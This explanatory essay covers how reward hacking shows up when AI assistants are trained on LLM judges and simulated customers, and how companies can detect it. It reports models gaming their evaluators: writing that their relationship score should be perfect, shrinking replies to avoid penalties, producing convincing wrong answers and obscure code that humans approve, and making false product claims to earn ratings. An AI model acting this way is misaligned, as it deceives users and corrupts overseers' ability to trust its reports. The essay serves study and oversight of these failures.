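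OSIM-8B learned to exploit its judge during training. An LLM judge scored its social conversations on several qualities, including the relationship between the characters, and the model learned to write into the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. Zhou and colleagues added a detector for this trick and penalised the model whenever the detector flagged it. The detected rate fell from between 20 and 25 percent to almost zero, though the model may also have learned versions the detector misses.

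On other tasks, the judge deducted points for each mistake it found in the model's replies. The replies shrank to phrases such as "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing to get wrong. The short replies stopped after the researchers changed the scoring and, on some of these tasks, also rewarded replies that were closer to real people's in length and wording. If a company trained a simulated customer like Ruth this way without noticing the problem, she would say she is fine whatever the assistant recommended.

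### Is silence a defect?

A simulated customer's failure to object is a defect in the simulator only if the real customer would have objected. Training on real customers' reactions could teach the simulated Ruth to object when a letter says "as you rightly asked" nine times, but it wouldn't teach her to object to the tidy letter, which the real Ruth would accept.

People often say nothing when an assistant has manipulated them. Suppose one customer in five notices the manipulation and one in 20 of those complains. In a perfectly realistic simulation, customers would then complain in only 1 percent of manipulated conversations. The company could still learn from these complaints, because simulating 100,000 of these conversations would produce about 1,000 complaints without harming any real customers. But a simulator that is slightly too agreeable might produce no complaints.

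A simulated conversation also ends long before the first annual statement, which is when the real Ruth may complain. The company can skip ahead by showing the simulated Ruth a statement and asking whether she would choose the same plan again. It can ask every simulated customer this question, whereas it hears only from the real customers who decide to call.

This makes silence during the conversation less important, but it relies on the simulator answering questions about its satisfaction as a person would, which is where OSIM-8B did worst in the comparison. Training on human behaviour has so far improved simulators' unprompted reactions more than the answers the company would need.

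For an audit, a simulated customer who understands charges, distrusts flattery and objects to anything unclear may be more useful than a realistic one. This customer would predict Ruth's ratings poorly, but its objections would show the auditor which letters to examine. The company would have to keep it out of the assistant's training, or the assistant would learn to satisfy it too, and a lack of objections would again be weak evidence that the advice was good.

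## Which exploits come to light when real people check the results?

The natural way to check a frozen model of a customer is to show real people the letters it approved. This catches mistakes that only the model makes, but misses mistakes that people make too, such as approving the tidy letter that Ruth would also have given five stars.

### Watching the true score fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a reward model's scores diverge from the judgements it was trained to predict as a system optimises harder for those scores. The researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language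 model for a smaller model's score, the *proxy score*, and recorded the large model's score, which they treated as the *true score*.

They tried two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

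The researchers fitted a curve to the true score for each method. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β reflects how quickly exploitation cancels that improvement. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the entire gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

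For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve can be written as a function of the number of letters. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing the best of 10 letters gives a true score of 0.83. The score peaks at 1.00 with 147 letters, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. These constants are invented, but the range of n is realistic. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

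Larger reward models and more training data made exploitation less severe. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping training earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score.

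A developer who saw only the proxy score would have seen steady progress in all these experiments. The researchers could see the fall only because they had a second judge, whose opinion they had defined as the truth. A savings company has no such judge. It can ask people, but Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, a source of error that their experiment leaves out.

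### How many letters should people read?

Suppose a share p of the approved letters contain an exploit, and a reviewer who reads one of these letters recognises the exploit with probability s. A randomly chosen review then catches an exploit with probability ps, and n independent reviews all fail with probability (1 − ps)^n. For a 95 percent chance of at least one catch, that probability has to fall to 0.05, which gives

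n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

| Share of letters with an exploit (p) | Chance that a reviewer recognises it (s) | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.2 | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | about 15,000 |
| any | 0 | no number is enough |

When ps is small, the formula is close to 3/(ps), so halving either p or s doubles the number of reviews needed. The company can raise p by choosing letters less randomly, for example by reading those with the highest scores or those on which two models disagree most, but this doesn't raise s. As s approaches zero, the number of reviews needed grows without limit, and the company can't tell from a clean result whether the letters are good or the reviewers fail to notice what is wrong with them.

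Catching one exploit may not be enough to alert the company, either. Among 15,000 letters, about 15 would contain an exploit, and reviewers would recognise about three of them. If reviewers also object to 1 percent of the good letters, those three objections will be mixed in with about 150 mistaken ones.

### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured something close to s with real people. They trained small language models to earn high scores from automatic judges and had people check answers from before and after training.

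In one task, the model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five experienced readers with the story in front of them had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

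In the other task, the model wrote programs. Its reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with two or three simple tests. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests.

| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
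|---|---|---|---|
| Change in people's approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| People's error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the answers' correctness in any of the three set-ups, and slightly reduced it with the general reward model. A company that relied on the people checking the answers would have recorded an improvement in all three.

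With the general reward model, the share of wrong answers that people rejected fell from 53 to 30 percent. If 1 percent of answers were wrong, the number of reviews needed would rise from about 560 to about 1,000, which is still feasible. But tossing a coin would reject half of the wrong answers, so a reviewer who rejects 30 percent of them adds little beyond an occasional correct rejection by chance.

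The evaluators were still careful. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 for the untrained model's) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer of the small, separate functions that let a reader find a mistake, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. One of its wrong programs passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests but all of the evaluator's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, yet its mistake was easy to find. On questions about the stories, the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, such as quotations full of economic statistics.

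Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs without people, using a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly (an AUROC of 99.3 percent) on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. On the model that had learned from ordinary rewards, the best probe was hardly better than guessing. Success at detecting deliberately trained deception may therefore not carry over to errors that arise during ordinary training.

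### Did ordinary training cause the errors?

Later work casts doubt on the explanation for such errors. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward models hadn't seen the stories at all, so they couldn't recognise a right answer. On the unanswerable questions, the model could therefore only learn to sound convincing.

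They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both the model and its judge the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the exploitation disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy barely improved, although the exploitation did not return. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the training had cut off about a third of the problems, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this explained most of the effect.

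In the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team replied that many companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories also cut long texts. The team had deliberately withheld the story from the specialised reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

Real people still approved more of the trained model's wrong answers, which is the main fact about spot checks, but the critique weakens the claim that standard training tends to produce such answers. It also suggests that showing the judge the story is a partial remedy, because honest answers then became a good way to earn reward. A frozen customer that sees the assistant's letter but not the company's list of charges is in the same position as the judge without the story.

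Chandna and colleagues began to suspect a bug because, in their reruns of the original training, the model answered "A" almost every time in some runs and "B" almost every time in others. A reviewer who read a single answer would have seen nothing odd, since each came with a plausible argument. Counting the answers required no expertise. The company could likewise count how often its assistant recommends the expensive plan before it asks anyone to read a letter.

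Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products. They attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from paid annotators' feedback.

### Assistants that practised on simulated people

Researchers have also started to train assistants with simulated users and then test them with real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), the assistants differed only in the simulator they trained with. One simulator was an ordinary chat model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people sent to chatbots. Two LLM judges scored each conversation during training.

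The assistant that trained with the role-playing simulator seemed to improve a great deal, scoring 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, compared with 68.5 for the untrained assistant. But Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users are easier to please than people, so Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people to write blog posts, stories or personal statements with the assistants' help. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one.

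People chose the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator over the untrained one 50.6 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9 percent), so the large gain in simulation had almost completely disappeared. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator beat the untrained one 58.1 percent of the time.

Real people can expose this kind of failure, but here they did so only by comparing the trained assistant's replies with those of the untrained one. The trained assistant's replies weren't absurd, and some participants praised them for being thorough, so somebody who read a few of them on their own might well have approved. The comparison showed that the training had achieved nothing. Establishing this to within about four percentage points took at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants.

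The same problem showed up in a cheaper test. On the more realistic simulator, the assistant that had practised with the role-playing simulator scored 72.9, and the other scored 82.5. A company could run this comparison first and recruit people only for assistants that pass. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested their agents on nine simulators that weren't used in training. An agent that had practised with a simulator built from human conversations did better with all nine than one that had practised with GPT-5.5, so the gain is unlikely to have come from the quirks of one simulator. But all nine are language models, and they may share habits that people don't have.

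Training on simulated users can also transfer well to real people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested an assistant that asks people questions to find out what they have in mind. The researchers measured how much closer the conversation brought the result to a reference text or image. When both were texts, the similarity improved by 0.035 with the trained assistant and by 0.018 with the untrained one. People also answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an average of 2.8 instead of 4.9. The gain in similarity is more reassuring than a high rating would be, because the reference doesn't depend on whether people enjoyed the conversation.

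### Checking against the facts

Comparing results with a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, often called *ground truth*, can also expose shared errors, as calculating Ruth's charges would. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correct answers instead of convincing ones, the models' accuracy rose, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

People's own impressions of success can differ from the facts even when they have no reason to flatter anyone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a game with an AI's help and then played without it. They rated their success in the unassisted game higher than did 100 people who had never had help, but on average they held only 0.25 more discs out of a possible 64, which could be due to chance. People who rated themselves higher did tend to hold more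 discs (the correlation was 0.41), but the ratings would still have misled somebody who wanted to know whether the help had taught people anything.

When a calculation can't settle the matter, the company can give experts more time. In the story task, groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers, which the hurried readers often missed. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' expertise, so we can't tell from their experiment how quickly s would rise with either.

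Reviewers who spend longer on each letter also read fewer letters in the same time. If a review takes T minutes, the total time needed is about 3T/(ps), so slower reviews save time only if they raise s by a larger factor than they raise T. Suppose 1 percent of letters contain an exploit. If a reader who spends three minutes on each letter recognises the exploit one time in five, the company needs about 75 hours of reading. An expert who spends half an hour on each letter and recognises it four times in five would need about 187 hours. Many quick readers are therefore the better choice for crude exploits. But if the quick readers recognise the exploit only one time in 100, they need about 1,500 hours, eight times as long as the expert.

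### Ratings after the consequences are known

The company can also ask the same people later, when they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this *hindsight feedback* with shopping assistants. The assistant knew the features of three products and the customer didn't. The researchers trained one version on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings the customer gave after learning more about the chosen product, such as whether a television had the resolution the customer needed.

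Then 200 people shopped with the two assistants. Each person gave a rating from 1 to 5 after deciding, and another after finding out whether the product met their needs. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
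| Regret | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The value is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best choice scores 1.

A spot check that used immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between the two assistants. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, those ratings had no detectable relationship with the value of people's choices. That assistant had learned to make false claims that people could not check before rating the conversation, such as that a television had 8K resolution.

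Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. It can't influence the outcome in the same way, because a false claim about a television doesn't change its features. In training, the outcomes came from a simulation that ignored the assistant's words. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant therefore had nothing to gain by trying to distort the outcomes, even if the simulation was sometimes wrong.

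Users judging in hindsight can also miss some exploits. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they would not have regretted it if an assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant that put people off their trips by raising doubts about the weather, and it could have passed such a check. An assistant that has changed what its users want may also pass, because they will judge the outcome by their new tastes.

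Ruth also won't see the outcome for twenty years. The company could show her a projection for both plans and ask her to rate the advice again, but the figures would have to come from a calculator that takes no input from the assistant. If the assistant wrote the projection, it could distort that too.

### Why are finished conversations safer to judge?

A reviewer who reads Ruth's chats afterward is harder to manipulate than Ruth was. The assistant tailored its messages to the fears she had told it about, and it could change its approach whenever she hesitated. It can't respond to the reviewer, who has no savings at stake and hasn't spent weeks coming to trust it. The company can also give the same chats to several people who don't talk to each other, or show them to a reviewer in reverse order.

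The evidence for this is encouraging but thin. Two members of Poonsiriwong's team recognised manipulation in other people's chats far better than the volunteers did in their own, but the team members had advantages besides not having taken part in the chats.

Arguments that work on nearly everyone can also mislead reviewers who never talk to the model. Wen's evaluators only read finished answers and programs, and the model's training still made them worse at judging.

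Reviewers may also miss harm that depends on the person. If their sample includes the conversation, they can see from the text that a simulated therapist is encouraging one of the vulnerable 2 percent to give in to temptation. They will find it harder to see that an ordinary remark about timid savers frightened Ruth in particular, so they need her earlier messages as well as the assistant's final recommendation.

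As with any other check, this protection lasts only while the reviewers' verdicts stay out of the training.

### Human ratings wear out

Reviews cost money, so a company will be tempted to collect one set of human ratings, keep it out of the training and test every new version of its frozen customer against it. The first test is fair, but each time the company keeps the version that did best, it also selects for versions that matched those particular ratings by chance.

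Suppose the company has 400 pairs of letters and knows which letter people preferred in each. It builds 100 versions of the frozen customer, each of which would predict people's choices correctly 70 percent of the time in the long run. On 400 pairs, chance typically moves a version's score by about 2.3 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the luckiest of the 100 will score about 2.5 times that far above the average, or about 76 percent. On 400 new pairs, it would fall back to about 70 percent. The original ratings are as accurate as ever, but once the company has used them to choose a version, they are no longer an independent check on it.

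Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much improvement a fixed set of comparisons can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, then

improvement ≈ constant × √(the smaller of ln M and K)

With few comparisons, ln M is the smaller number, and optimising harder brings no further real improvement. The upper limit holds no matter how the developer uses the comparisons. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results, although a large reward model again stood in for people.

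Old ratings are a poor substitute for new kinds of evidence because the improvement that a set of ratings can support grows only with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons in the set. Doubling that improvement requires raising M to the fourth power, so a company with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The same reasoning applies to ratings that the company calls a test set if it keeps choosing assistants by their results on it, because it is then slowly training on them.

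Fresh ratings help because they cover the letters the assistant writes now, rather than those it wrote before training. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model k times during training would add βd ln k to the true score. They had not tested this and expected it to hold only up to some number of rounds.

It also matters who gives the new ratings. The assistant may already have influenced customers who have been talking to it for weeks. The company can avoid this by asking people who have never used the assistant, and by replacing each set of ratings after using it for a few decisions.
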